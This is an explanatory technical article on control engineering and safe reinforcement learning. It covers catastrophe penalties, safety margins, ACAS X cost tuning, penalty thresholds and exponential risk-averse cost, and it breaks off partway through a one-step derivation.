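# Planning to avoid catastrophe in control tasks: action cost, safety margins and risk-averse objectives

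## A controller that pays to stay away from failure

Control engineering is the study of how to make a changing system behave as its designer intends. A controller, which may be a person, a mechanism or a program, repeatedly measures the system and acts on it, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. Many controlled systems can fail irreversibly. An aircraft can hit a mountain, a satellite can collide with debris, and a power line can start a wildfire. The controller can usually make such a failure less likely by acting earlier, harder or more often, but doing so uses fuel or time, causes wear, or loses progress. Planning to avoid catastrophe largely means deciding how much of this to accept in return for a lower risk of failure, and expressing that decision as an objective that a computer can optimise.

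### The control loop

For example, a controller might drive a vehicle along a mountain road in gusting wind, with a drop on the right. The *state* is the information about the present that the controller needs to predict what comes next, here the vehicle's distance to the drop, speed and heading. The *action* is what the controller chooses, such as a steering angle or a touch of the brake. The *disturbance* is a random push that the controller does not choose, here the gust. Several times a second, the controller reads the state and picks an action, which combines with the gust to produce the next state. In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance and t the time step. Reading the state afresh before each action, which engineers call feedback, lets the controller correct for unforeseen gusts.

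Because nobody knows the gusts in advance, the planner looks for a *policy* rather than a fixed list of steering angles. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the vehicle may be in. A crude policy would be "Steer left whenever the edge is nearer than two metres."

To compare policies, the planner needs a cost for each step and usually another for the state in which the run ends. Part of this is *action cost*, the cost of acting at all. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, give the example of blood cancer treatment, where the cost at each step may be the drug dose and the final cost may be the gap between the patient's blood cell counts and the healthy range. On the mountain road, the action cost is the fuel and time the vehicle uses to slow down or take a wider line.

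States, actions, random transitions and costs together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of planning under uncertainty. "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, whatever happened earlier. This assumption makes it possible to plan backwards. At the end of the run the cost of each state is simply its final cost. One step earlier, the planner takes each state in turn and works out, for every available action, the cost of acting plus the average cost of wherever the gust may leave the vehicle. It keeps the cheapest action, records the resulting figure for that state, and moves back another step:

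Jₜ(x) = minimum over u of { cost(x, u) + E[ Jₜ₊₁( f(x, u, W) ) ] }

Here Jₜ(x) is the lowest expected cost from state x at time t onwards, and E is the average over the random disturbance W. Suppose that going over the edge costs 1,000. In some state, the vehicle has a 1% chance of going over at the next gust if it holds its course, and a 0.1% chance if it steers away at a cost of 2. If there are no other costs, holding the course has an expected cost of 10 and steering away has one of 3, so the planner chooses to steer away and assigns that state a cost of 3. It then uses this value to calculate the costs of the states that lead there, so the risk of going over raises the cost of positions well away from the edge.

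### What counts as a catastrophe

Here, a catastrophe is a failure that the system does not recover from and that causes a loss far larger than any action cost. Once the vehicle has left the road, for example, no later action brings it back. An engineer can treat a failure with only one of these features as one more cost to add up. A scraped door may be permanent, but the loss is small, and a week-long road closure is expensive but temporary.

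A planner can model a catastrophe in two ways. It can add a state that the system cannot leave, so that every action taken at the bottom of the drop leaves the system there. Or it can assign the catastrophe a very large loss, the *catastrophe penalty* K, in the same units as action cost.

In a problem with many steps, it is wise to use both the penalty K and the inescapable failure state. With only the penalty, a simulated vehicle could fall, incur K, return to the road at the next step and fall again. Now suppose the failure state is inescapable but there is no penalty, driving costs 1 per step and lying at the bottom costs nothing. A vehicle with a hundred steps left then minimises its cost by driving off the edge at once. Adding a one-off penalty of K prevents this only if K is larger than the cost of the rest of the journey.

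Irreversibility also changes how small risks add up. If the vehicle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going over at each step, its chance of surviving a thousand steps is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A recoverable penalty with the same odds would occur about once on average over those steps, and the vehicle would continue driving afterward.

### Three meanings of "safety margin"

Engineers use "safety margin" for at least three quantities. The simplest is the distance to failure, such as two metres between a vehicle's wheels and a drop. The same two metres gives less protection in a gale than in a breeze, so it helps to divide the distance by the typical size of the disturbance, measured as its standard deviation. We call the result m. If gusts shift the vehicle with a standard deviation of half a metre, a distance of two metres gives m = 4.

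Another sense starts from a probability. The designer picks a small fraction, say 1%, and asks how much room the vehicle needs so that only 1% of gusts push it farther than that. Statisticians call this amount a quantile. In finance, where the random quantity is a loss, it is called *value at risk*, which Wang and Chapman define at level α as the smallest number z such that the loss is at most z with probability at least 1 − α. For a disturbance with the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the value exceeded 5% of the time is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, the value exceeded 1% of the time is 2.33 above, and the value exceeded 0.1% of the time is 3.09 above.

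Converting between distance from failure and probability of failure is easy when the distribution is known. Otherwise, a margin in standard deviations gives little information about the probability. A normally distributed gust exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations about once in 740 tries, but for other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the figure can be almost one in ten.

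The stability margin of a feedback loop is something else again, because it concerns errors in the controller's picture of the vehicle and has nothing to do with where the vehicle is. Suppose that at each step the controller corrects a fraction k of the vehicle's deviation from its intended line. Apart from new gusts, the deviation is then multiplied by (1 − k) each time. With k = 0.5 it halves. As k grows past 1 the vehicle overshoots the line, and past 2 each swing is larger than the last. So a controller with k = 0.5 can tolerate steering up to four times as strong as its designer assumed, and engineers would say that it has a *gain margin* of 4. Now let the controller work from a measurement that is one step old. The swings begin to grow at k = 1 instead of 2, and the gain margin falls to 2. (A related quantity, the phase margin, measures how much extra lag the loop can bear.)

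A vehicle can be far from the drop while its control loop is close to instability, or the reverse. Increasing one margin can reduce another. In the loop without delay, raising k from 0.5 to 1 reduces the vehicle's typical deviation from its line from 1.15 to 1.00 times the standard deviation of a gust, which leaves more room at the edge, but it also cuts the gain margin from 4 to 2.

### The edge problem

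Most of what the different objectives do can already be seen in a problem with a single decision. An agent chooses a margin m from an edge. Each unit of margin costs c. A random disturbance W, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one, then pushes the agent towards the edge. If W exceeds m the agent goes over and loses K; otherwise it loses nothing more. An agent that minimises expected cost and nothing else is *risk-neutral*, and its objective is

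c·m + K·P(W > m)

where P(W > m) is the probability that the disturbance exceeds the margin. The first term rises steadily with m and the second falls. Take c = 1, K = 1,000 and a normal disturbance. At a margin of 2 the agent pays 2 for its position and has a 2.3% chance of disaster, which makes an expected cost of about 24.8. At a margin of 3 the total is about 4.4. At a margin of 5 the chance of disaster is below one in a million, but the total has gone back up to 5.0, nearly all of it action cost. The best margin lies in between, at the point where a little more room costs just as much as the expected loss it removes.

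This is a Markov decision process with one step. There is no feedback, since the agent cannot observe again after the gust begins. All failures are equally bad, the agent knows the distribution of W, and moving away from this edge does not bring it closer to another. Real control tasks break every one of these assumptions, but this problem is small enough to solve by hand under almost any objective, which makes it a fair basis for comparison.

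### Why expected cost may not be enough

Two policies can have the same expected cost but very different distributions of cost. Suppose the first costs 5 every time, while the second costs 4 but in one run out of a thousand also ends in a catastrophe costing 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 5, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either, while someone who fears catastrophe would choose the first. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) uses the term "risk neutral" for this indifference to everything about a cost distribution except its mean.

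Raising K breaks the tie between these two policies, and a defender of expected cost can reasonably argue that K was too low if the first policy really is better. At the new K, though, the agent is indifferent between some other pair. A risk-neutral agent with a fixed K will also accept at most K·p in added cost to remove a risk of probability p entirely. For K = 1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand risk, that limit is 1. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) found a similar limit in expected-utility theory, which averages a person's valuation of outcomes instead of the raw cost. The share of utility that a person may give up to prevent a catastrophe has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability.

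The argument that outcomes average out in the long run doesn't help much either, because an agent that has gone over the edge cannot continue. *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* proves that, even when play continues, someone who maximises expected utility and would never accept a particular favourable bet once cannot rationally accept a long series of such bets.

The smallest change the designer can make is to keep the average and choose a larger weight K. A bigger change is to how the agent averages outcomes. Exponential cost makes large losses count for more than their size, and conditional value at risk averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The designer can also impose a limit, either by capping the probability of failure or by requiring the agent to stay within a set of states from which it can still avoid failure. These categories overlap. Wang and Chapman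 group limits on failure probability with the risk-neutral methods, because the probability of failure is the average of a quantity that is 1 when failure happens and 0 when it does not. They add that such limits are a poor guide when some harm is inevitable and what matters is its severity, as when a storm will overflow the sewers whatever the operator does.

A planner can also ignore probabilities and plan for the worst case. Wang and Chapman credit this approach with great success in aerospace, but they say that the designer must know the bounds of the disturbance with reasonable certainty, that those bounds must not shift unexpectedly, and that the resulting policy must not be too cautious to use. The edge problem shows why the bounds matter. If no gust can exceed some size b, a worst-case planner keeps a margin of exactly b, as long as that costs less than K. But if gusts are normally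 distributed, they have no upper bound, so the worst case at every margin is a fall, with a cost of c·m + K. The planner minimises this cost by setting m to zero, which leaves the vehicle on the very edge.

### Origins

These ideas came from finance and operations research as much as from control. A. D. Roy published "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" in Econometrica in 1952. A later *Comment* describes the aim of his rule as economic survival, which the investor pursues by choosing the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster. (In the edge problem, this rule alone would keep increasing the margin m, because it doesn't penalise a larger m. An investor's budget prevents this.) Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, added constant risk aversion to the Markov decision process and gave procedures for finding the best policy over finite and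 infinite horizons. Whittle (1981), building on work by Jacobson, applied a risk-sensitive criterion to the classic control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and normally distributed noise, and showed that the best controller stays linear when this criterion replaces expected cost. Conditional value at risk came into wide use after Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave a practical way to minimise it. They recommended their method to brokerage firms, mutual funds and other businesses that evaluate risks, and noted that it would also work outside finance.

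## Putting a price on catastrophe

The most direct way to tell an agent how much action cost to accept for safety is to assign catastrophe a penalty K and have the agent minimise expected cost. Its caution then depends on K, the action cost and how the disturbance behaves. The edge problem is simple enough to show how much each matters.

### How much margin a penalty buys

The agent minimises c·m + K·P(W > m). If it moves slightly farther from the edge, it pays c per unit of distance, and its chance of falling drops at a rate equal to the height of the disturbance's probability curve at m. At the best margin the extra cost equals the saving. For a normal disturbance with a standard deviation of one, this means

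c = K · e^(−m²/2) / √(2π)

and solving for m gives

m* = √( 2 ln( K / (c√(2π)) ) ).

With c = 1 and K = 1,000, the best margin is 3.46 and the expected cost is 3.73. The best margin depends only on the ratio of K to c, so halving the cost of margin changes it as much as doubling the penalty. The formula no longer applies when K is less than about 2.5 times c. Even the first step away from the edge then raises the expected cost, so the agent keeps no margin.

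The margin depends on K through the square root of a logarithm, so it grows very slowly as K increases. Raising the penalty from one million to ten million moves the agent from 5.08 to 5.51. A tenfold error in K therefore makes little difference to the margin, provided the gusts are normally distributed.

Suppose instead that large gusts are much more common, and that the probability of one exceeding m is 1/m² for any m above 1. The same balance of cost and saving now reads c = 2K/m³, which gives

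m* = (2K/c)^(1/3).

This disturbance has infinite variance, so m is measured in fixed units of distance, not standard deviations. But a probability near 1/m² can also arise when the variance is finite. Among all disturbances with mean zero and a standard deviation of one, the highest possible probability of reaching m is 1/(1 + m²). An agent that knew only the mean and standard deviation of the gusts, and assumed the worst case at every margin, would choose almost the same distances.

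| Penalty K (c = 1) | Best margin, normal gusts | Chance of falling | Best margin, heavy-tailed gusts | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.72 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 | 2.9 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁴ | 4.07 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 27 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁶ | 5.08 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 126 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁸ | 5.92 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 585 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

With a failure penalty K of 100, a heavy-tailed disturbance requires a margin of 5.8. Under normally distributed gusts, the same margin would require a penalty of more than fifty million. The tail of the disturbance can therefore matter far more than the penalty, and a designer with a month to work on the problem would usually do better to study rare gusts than to refine K.

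The two agents also divide their costs differently. At K = 10⁶ under normal gusts, the agent has a position cost of 5.08 and an expected loss from falling of only 0.19, so nearly all of its cost is prevention. Under heavy-tailed gusts, the expected loss is always half the position cost. At the same K, the agent facing these gusts has a position cost of 126 and still falls about 330 times as often as the agent facing normal gusts. If it wrongly assumed normal gusts and kept a margin of 5.08, it would fall about once in 26 tries.

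### Pricing alerts and collisions in the cockpit

Engineers have set such penalties in aircraft collision avoidance. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision threatens. Its designers wrote its many rules by hand. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) proposed to the US Federal Aviation Administration that engineers instead build a probabilistic model of the aircraft, assign penalties to alerts and collisions, and have a computer work out the rules. ACAS X grew out of this approach.

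ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. The state includes the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical rates and the time left before a possible collision. The actions are the available advisories, including the option of issuing none. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a model with as many as ten million states. A desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes by working backwards from the moment of possible collision, as in the mountain road example, and stored the result in a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second and looks up the action with the lowest expected cost.

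This model assigns a large penalty to near mid-air collisions and small penalties to advisories, with additional penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent. Some of the resulting behaviour surprised engineers who had spent years on TCAS. When another aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, the computed logic may wait before alerting, because within a few seconds it may become clear which aircraft will end up above the other. An immediate alert might be unnecessary, or it might send the pilot the wrong way and require a reversal. The model penalizes both mistakes, so waiting is worthwhile.

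A simplified version of the model also issued no alert when fewer than five seconds remained. It assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert would have incurred a penalty without preventing anything. The full model assigns some probability to a wide range of response times.

The designers then had to choose the costs. Each set of costs produces a table, which is simulated to estimate its alert rate and collision risk. Raising the cost of an alert leads to fewer alerts but more collisions. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of this work, during which the team revised the costs and recomputed the table nine times. The team counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet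 horizontally. The cost function also included costs for starting, strengthening, reversing and changing advisories, and a small reward for ending one.

The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often, which disrupts traffic more than an instruction to level off. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a second penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the aircraft's current one. Over the next six versions, instructions to level off or limit vertical speed replaced many of the climbs and descents. The second penalty let the optimiser distinguish between alerts by how much they changed the aircraft's vertical rate, which the earlier penalties had not done, so it did more than move the system along the old curve.

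In simulation, the final version of ACAS X was safer than TCAS and issued fewer alerts. For every hundred near collisions that would have happened without any avoidance system, 3.60 remained with TCAS and 1.48 with ACAS X. ACAS X also caused half as many near collisions as TCAS did. Disruptive alerts fell by 28%, and alerts overall fell by at least half (Holland and colleagues give 50% in one place and 59% in another). The team estimated collision risk from millions of encounters generated by a model of US airspace, and took most of the alert rates from replays of more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert.

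The team had to match or beat TCAS on every measure, so it adjusted the costs, including K, until the simulated behaviour met that standard. It did not have to judge the value of the lives lost in a collision. This is a sensible way to set a penalty when a good reference system exists, but the costs are not tuned for situations that the simulations leave out. The 2012 version issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, an increase of over a third, because its designers had not included those approaches in the model. They later assigned those approaches to a separate table.

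Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* raises a similar concern about the simulations used for tuning. Validation studies have usually simulated each encounter without altimeter error and added the error to the result afterwards. Stroeve put the errors inside the simulation, where they can change which advisory the pilots receive. In encounters with horizontal turns, this raised the estimated probability of a near collision by 63% for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and by 5.6% for TCAS II, which airliners now carry. ACAS Xa started from a much lower risk in those encounters, so its larger increase doesn't make TCAS II safer. Stroeve suggests that the increase may have been larger because designers had tuned the costs against simulations with the simpler treatment of error. In the same experiments, differences in how pilots responded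 mattered much more than the choice between the two systems.

He found a stranger failure in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Besides last-minute advisories, ACAS Xu gives the remote pilot earlier guidance on which headings to avoid to stay well clear of other traffic. In one simulation, two drones flew at the same speed on courses that met at 45 degrees, and one remote pilot followed the guidance strictly. That drone turned away, turned back towards its course as soon as the guidance permitted, met the same conflict and turned away again. It never got past the other aircraft. Computer scientists call this *livelock*, in which interacting processes keep changing state without finishing their tasks. When both pilots followed the guidance, the two drones pushed each other farther and farther from their destinations.

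Small changes could end the cycle. At a higher speed, the drone passed in front of the other aircraft after flying 10.6 kilometres farther than planned. When Stroeve added sensor errors and variable delays, some runs still ended in livelock, but in one the drone passed behind the other aircraft after flying only 3.3 extra kilometres.

The livelocked flights maintained separation but lacked progress. Lost progress is also an action cost, though a single turn adds little to it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the designers penalized it too lightly, because the published standards for ACAS Xa and Xu don't include the cost functions. The approximate method that produces the guidance may also be at fault, since it need not find the best policy, and Stroeve notes that the simulated pilot's habit of steering back to the planned course contributed. A backward calculation over the whole flight,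 with a realistic penalty for distance, would include the cost of every future turn when choosing the first.

### How large a penalty is large enough

The designers of ACAS X accepted some risk of collision. In other tasks, the designer wants a policy that never fails and would like to know how large K must be to produce one. In the edge problem, no finite K is large enough if the gusts are normally distributed, but a finite K can be enough if they are bounded. Suppose W is equally likely to take any value between −1.73 and 1.73, which again gives a standard deviation of one. Each unit of margin up to 1.73 then reduces the risk by the same amount, so the agent keeps either no margin or the full 1.73. With c = 1, it switches to the full margin at K = 3.46. Above that, the agent never falls, and raising K further changes nothing.

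(Bounded gusts alone don't guarantee this. If they become steadily rarer towards their limit, with a probability curve that drops to zero there, the agent always stops slightly short of full protection.)

Researchers have found similar thresholds for problems with many steps, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error. Researchers in this field usually maximise *reward*, which is cost with the sign reversed. They also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

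Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a short derivation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. A car approaching a pedestrian is in an *irrecoverable* state once even full braking would be too late to prevent a collision, although it has not hit anyone yet. Thomas and colleagues assume that an irrecoverable state always leads to failure within H steps. For the car, H is at most the time needed to stop. After failure, the system stays where it is and incurs a penalty of C at every later step.

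Rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action can at best earn r_max for H steps, after which the agent loses C at each step. With discounting, this is worth at most

[ r_max(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H ] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leaves the agent in a state from which it can avoid failure for ever. At worst it then earns r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and rearranging gives

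C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.11 when H = 10, 1.7 when H = 100 and 151 when H = 500. The first figure is small because C applies at every step from failure onward. An endless penalty of 0.11 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure. If failure is ten steps away, discounting reduces that single penalty to 9.6, which just cancels the discounted value of ten steps of the highest possible reward. With H = 500, the equivalent single penalty is about 15,000, because discounting reduces a failure 500 steps ahead to less than 1% of its weight.

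Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general threshold for a penalty p that the agent pays once. They also assume that the system has no random disturbance and that failure follows within a fixed time T once the agent can no longer avoid it. In continuous time the threshold is

p* = (R·τ − V_min)·e^(T/τ) − R·τ.

R is the highest rate of reward available in states from which failure has become inevitable. V_min is the lowest value of any state that is still safe, assuming the agent acts as well as it safely can from there. The constant τ is the time over which discounting shrinks a reward by a factor of about 2.7. For every penalty above p*, each optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and performs the original task as well as any policy that does so. Raising the penalty further in such a system does not change this behaviour, whereas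 under normal gusts every increase in K adds a little more margin.

Their example is a robot crossing a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and a badly chosen reward gives it 1 unit per unit of time while falling. With τ = 1 and a shelf that takes five units of time to cross, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five.

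A poorly chosen reward can account for much of the required penalty. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of altitudes. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target altitude, any penalty above zero was enough, because a satellite that crashes or drifts away never receives the reward. When they instead rewarded it for being near that altitude at any speed, it received rewards even while moving too fast to be saved, and the smallest sufficient penalty rose to 111 times the reward for a single step. Before raising K again, a designer should therefore check whether the task reward also rewards the agent in states it cannot survive.

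These theorems make two strong assumptions. Every safe state must have an action that is certain to keep the system safe, and the agent must know which action that is. Thomas and colleagues relax the second assumption by letting the agent's model predict a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state and the agent plans for the worst one, the agent can still recognise safe actions in many situations. But the algorithm they ran averages over several models instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. This version had far fewer failures on simulated walking robots than several competing methods, but the proof doesn't cover it.

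Another possible problem is that many smooth mathematical models have no fixed time to failure T, because a system that starts extremely close to the boundary of safety can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues answer that real machines usually fail sooner than such models predict.

### Penalties when outcomes are random

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a threshold when actions have random results. They can't demand that the agent never fails, so they call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible from every starting state. They consider tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in a failure. Their penalty must exceed

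(R_max − R_min) × D / κ

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step. (If the largest ordinary loss for a step is bigger than this, the penalty must exceed that loss instead.) D, which they call the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish from any state. The *controllability* κ compares policies two at a time. For each pair it takes the largest difference, over all starting states, in their chances of ending safely, and κ is the smallest of these figures.

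Dividing by κ makes sense because a penalty influences the agent only through differences in the probability of failure. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the task can last 100 steps, the threshold is 100 when κ = 1, as in a system without randomness where the goal is reachable. The threshold rises to 10,000 when the best and second-best policies differ by only one percentage point in their chance of success.

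In the edge problem, the required penalty K can be very large. Suppose the agent chooses between margins of 5 and 6 under normally distributed gusts, with c = 1. The larger margin has an action cost one unit higher and lowers the chance of falling by about 2.9 in ten million, so the agent chooses it only if K is above 3.5 million. If the agent can choose any margin, the failure probabilities of two margins can be arbitrarily close. Controllability is then zero, and the theorem gives no finite penalty.

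Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim the converse, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task's rewards. This claim is too strong, because in their own example, a chain of four states, a smaller penalty that leaves out D still produces safe policies for some levels of randomness. Their formula is better read as giving a sufficient penalty than the smallest one that works.

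### An infinite penalty

A sufficient penalty may have to be enormous, but making it infinite fails when gusts are normally distributed. Every margin then leaves some chance of falling, so every margin has an infinite expected cost and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The usual solution is to rank policies by their probability of failure and to compare action costs only when those probabilities are exactly equal. This is called *strict priority*, or lexicographic ordering.

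Strict priority works well when gusts are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. All margins of 1.73 or more have a failure probability of zero, so the agent chooses the one with the lowest action cost. Any K above 3.46 would have led to the same choice. Under unbounded noise, no two margins have the same probability of failure, so action cost, which only breaks ties, never affects the choice. An agent limited to ten units of margin uses all ten, although the tenth lowers its chance of falling by only about one in nine billion billion. On the mountain road, the vehicle stays parked because that gives it the smallest chance of going over the edge.

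The case for strict priority is that some losses should not be traded. Any finite K implies that enough saved fuel, or enough flights arriving on time, would justify a death, and many people believe that no amount would. A finite penalty also has a practical weakness, because it is sufficient only for the range of rewards the designer had in mind. With H = 500, Thomas and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 151 for rewards of up to 1, but about 1,500 for rewards of up to 10. If the agent finds a way to earn ten times what anyone expected, a penalty that once guaranteed safety may no longer be large enough.

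Critics reply that strict priority requires unlimited effort for negligible reductions in risk. The tenth unit of margin might add more action cost than everything else the agent does, and the one-in-nine-billion-billion improvement is far smaller than any plausible error in the model of the gusts. The rule also works badly when there is a second kind of catastrophe. If avoiding the edge ranks above avoiding pedestrians, the agent will accept a large increase in the risk to pedestrians for the slightest reduction in the risk of going over. People who say that they would never trade safety for convenience still drive to work, which suggests that they object to some trade-offs between the two but not all.

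In practice, the reply is decisive wherever the agent cannot bring the risk to zero. Where it can, strict priority requires nothing unreasonable, but a large enough finite penalty usually produces the same behaviour. Massiani and colleagues reach a related view on mathematical grounds. They consider their own definition of safety unsuitable when disturbances leave no state from which the system can certainly stay safe, and they suggest limiting the risk instead. They also expect that penalising failure in that case would make the controller worse at its task.

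A compromise keeps the order of priorities but adds some slack. The planner first finds the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve, then picks the policy with the lowest action cost among those within a small amount ε of that minimum. In the edge problem with at most ten units of margin and ε set to one in a million, the agent stops at 4.75 and saves more than half of its budget. Unlike a fixed limit on the probability of failure, this rule can always be satisfied by at least one policy. If even the safest policy fails 1% of the time in a storm, the agent accepts a failure probability of up to 1% plus ε.

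A relative slack, such as permission to double the minimum probability of catastrophe, achieves almost nothing here because it only lets the agent reduce its margin from 10 to 9.93. An absolute slack should apply to the whole run, because a small extra risk at every step adds up. Slack also brings back the exchange rate that strict priority was supposed to remove, since a risk-neutral agent would choose the same margin of 4.75 if the penalty for catastrophe were about 200,000.

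### What large penalties do to learning

In theory, a penalty above the threshold can be as large as the designer likes, but the excess makes it harder for an agent to learn from experience. At K = 10⁶ and the best margin of 5.08, the agent in the edge problem falls about once in five million tries. After a million tries, it has an 83% chance of never having fallen. The margin then looks wasteful, and a simple learner will move closer to the edge. The agent would need roughly 500 million tries to estimate the expected loss at that margin to within about 10%.

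A very large penalty can cause the opposite error after a single fall. A loss of a million outweighs everything else the agent has learned about the area, so the agent may avoid it altogether, including a safe route through it. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without entering lava, and where a random action replaced the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time. With larger penalties, the agent took longer to settle on a policy.

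Both groups working on reinforcement learning therefore let the program set the penalty. Thomas and colleagues recompute C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated, and treat controllability as 1. In a random environment the resulting penalty is too low at first, but each accidental failure lowers the estimated values and so raises the penalty. The agent has to fail to learn how large the penalty should be, which is much less acceptable on a mountain road than in a simulator.

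The proof in *Safe Value Functions* relies on the values of safe states being independent of the values of doomed ones. A neural network that estimates both with the same parameters breaks this independence, so a huge penalty for failure can distort the estimates for safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

One easy improvement is to penalise failure as early as possible. If one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. On the mountain road, this means penalising the vehicle when its wheels leave the road, not when it reaches the valley floor. For the robot on the shelf, cutting the delay before the penalty from five units of time to one lowers the threshold from 295 to 4.4.

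## Exponential cost and the point where it breaks down

*Exponential cost* leaves the catastrophe penalty as it is and changes how the agent averages. The agent takes the exponential of the total cost C of every possible run, averages those exponentials over the disturbance, and uses a logarithm to return to the original units:

(1/θ) · log E[ exp(θ·C) ]

The designer chooses θ, a positive number that sets how cautious the agent is. If the cost never varies, the objective equals that cost at every θ. Adding a fixed amount to the cost of every outcome raises the objective by that amount and changes no decision. This property is the constant risk aversion that Howard and Matheson added to the Markov decision process.

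### How large costs come to dominate

For small θ, exp(θ·C) is close to 1 + θC + θ²C²/2. Averaging this, taking the logarithm and dividing by θ gives

E[C] + (θ/2)·Var(C) + terms of order θ² and higher.

*On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (Roulet, Fazel and colleagues, 2019) uses this expansion to explain what the objective adds to expected cost. When θ is small, the agent is slightly cautious and minimizes roughly the mean cost plus a penalty on its variance. The higher-order terms depend on the skewness and tail of the cost, and they dominate as θ grows.

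The policy considered earlier costs 4 and, in one run out of a thousand, also ends in a catastrophe costing 1,000, so its expected cost is 5. At θ = 0.0001 its exponential cost is 5.05, and the variance term accounts for nearly all of the difference from the expected cost. The exponential cost rises to 5.72 at θ = 0.001, 318 at θ = 0.01 and 935 at θ = 0.1. At θ = 0.1, the exponential of the catastrophe's cost is so large that multiplying it by a probability of one in a thousand barely lowers the result. To remove this risk, an agent with θ = 0.01 would accept up to 314 in extra cost, whereas a risk-neutral agent would accept at most 1.

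In the edge problem, the objective becomes

c·m + (1/θ) · log( 1 + p·(e^(θK) − 1) )

where p is the chance of falling at margin m. Under normal gusts the agent usually picks a margin at which the term containing p is tiny. It then behaves almost exactly like a risk-neutral agent with a penalty of (e^(θK) − 1)/θ.

| θ (c = 1, K = 1,000) | Equivalent risk-neutral penalty | Best margin, normal gusts |
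|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.46 |
| 0.001 | 1,718 | 3.61 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 million | 5.23 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 14.2 |

The margin grows with θ only until θ is near 500. At that point the agent would need about 1,000 units of margin, which would cost as much as the catastrophe. For larger θ it keeps no margin, as the worst-case planner does when gusts are unbounded.

Exponential cost is also convenient for planning. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a planner can still work backwards from the end of the run. It only has to replace the average in the earlier recursion with an exponential one:

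Jₜ(x) = minimum over u of { cost(x, u) + (1/θ) · log E[ exp( θ·Jₜ₊₁( f(x, u, W) ) ) ] }

*Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023) points out that exponential cost preserves *time consistency*, meaning that a plan that is best at the start is still best at later steps. Conditional value at risk lacks this property in general.

### One step, solved in full

Engineers mostly use exponential cost with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, because that case has an exact solution. A single step shows how it works. Let x be the vehicle's deviation from its intended line. The controller applies a correction u, a gust w with mean zero and variance σ² follows, and the next deviation is

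y = ax + u + w.

The cost is q·y² + r·u², where q is the price of being off the line and r is the price of steering. With θ/2 in the exponent, which tidies the algebra, the controller minimises

(2/θ) · log E[ exp( (θ/2)·(q·y² + r·u²) ) ].

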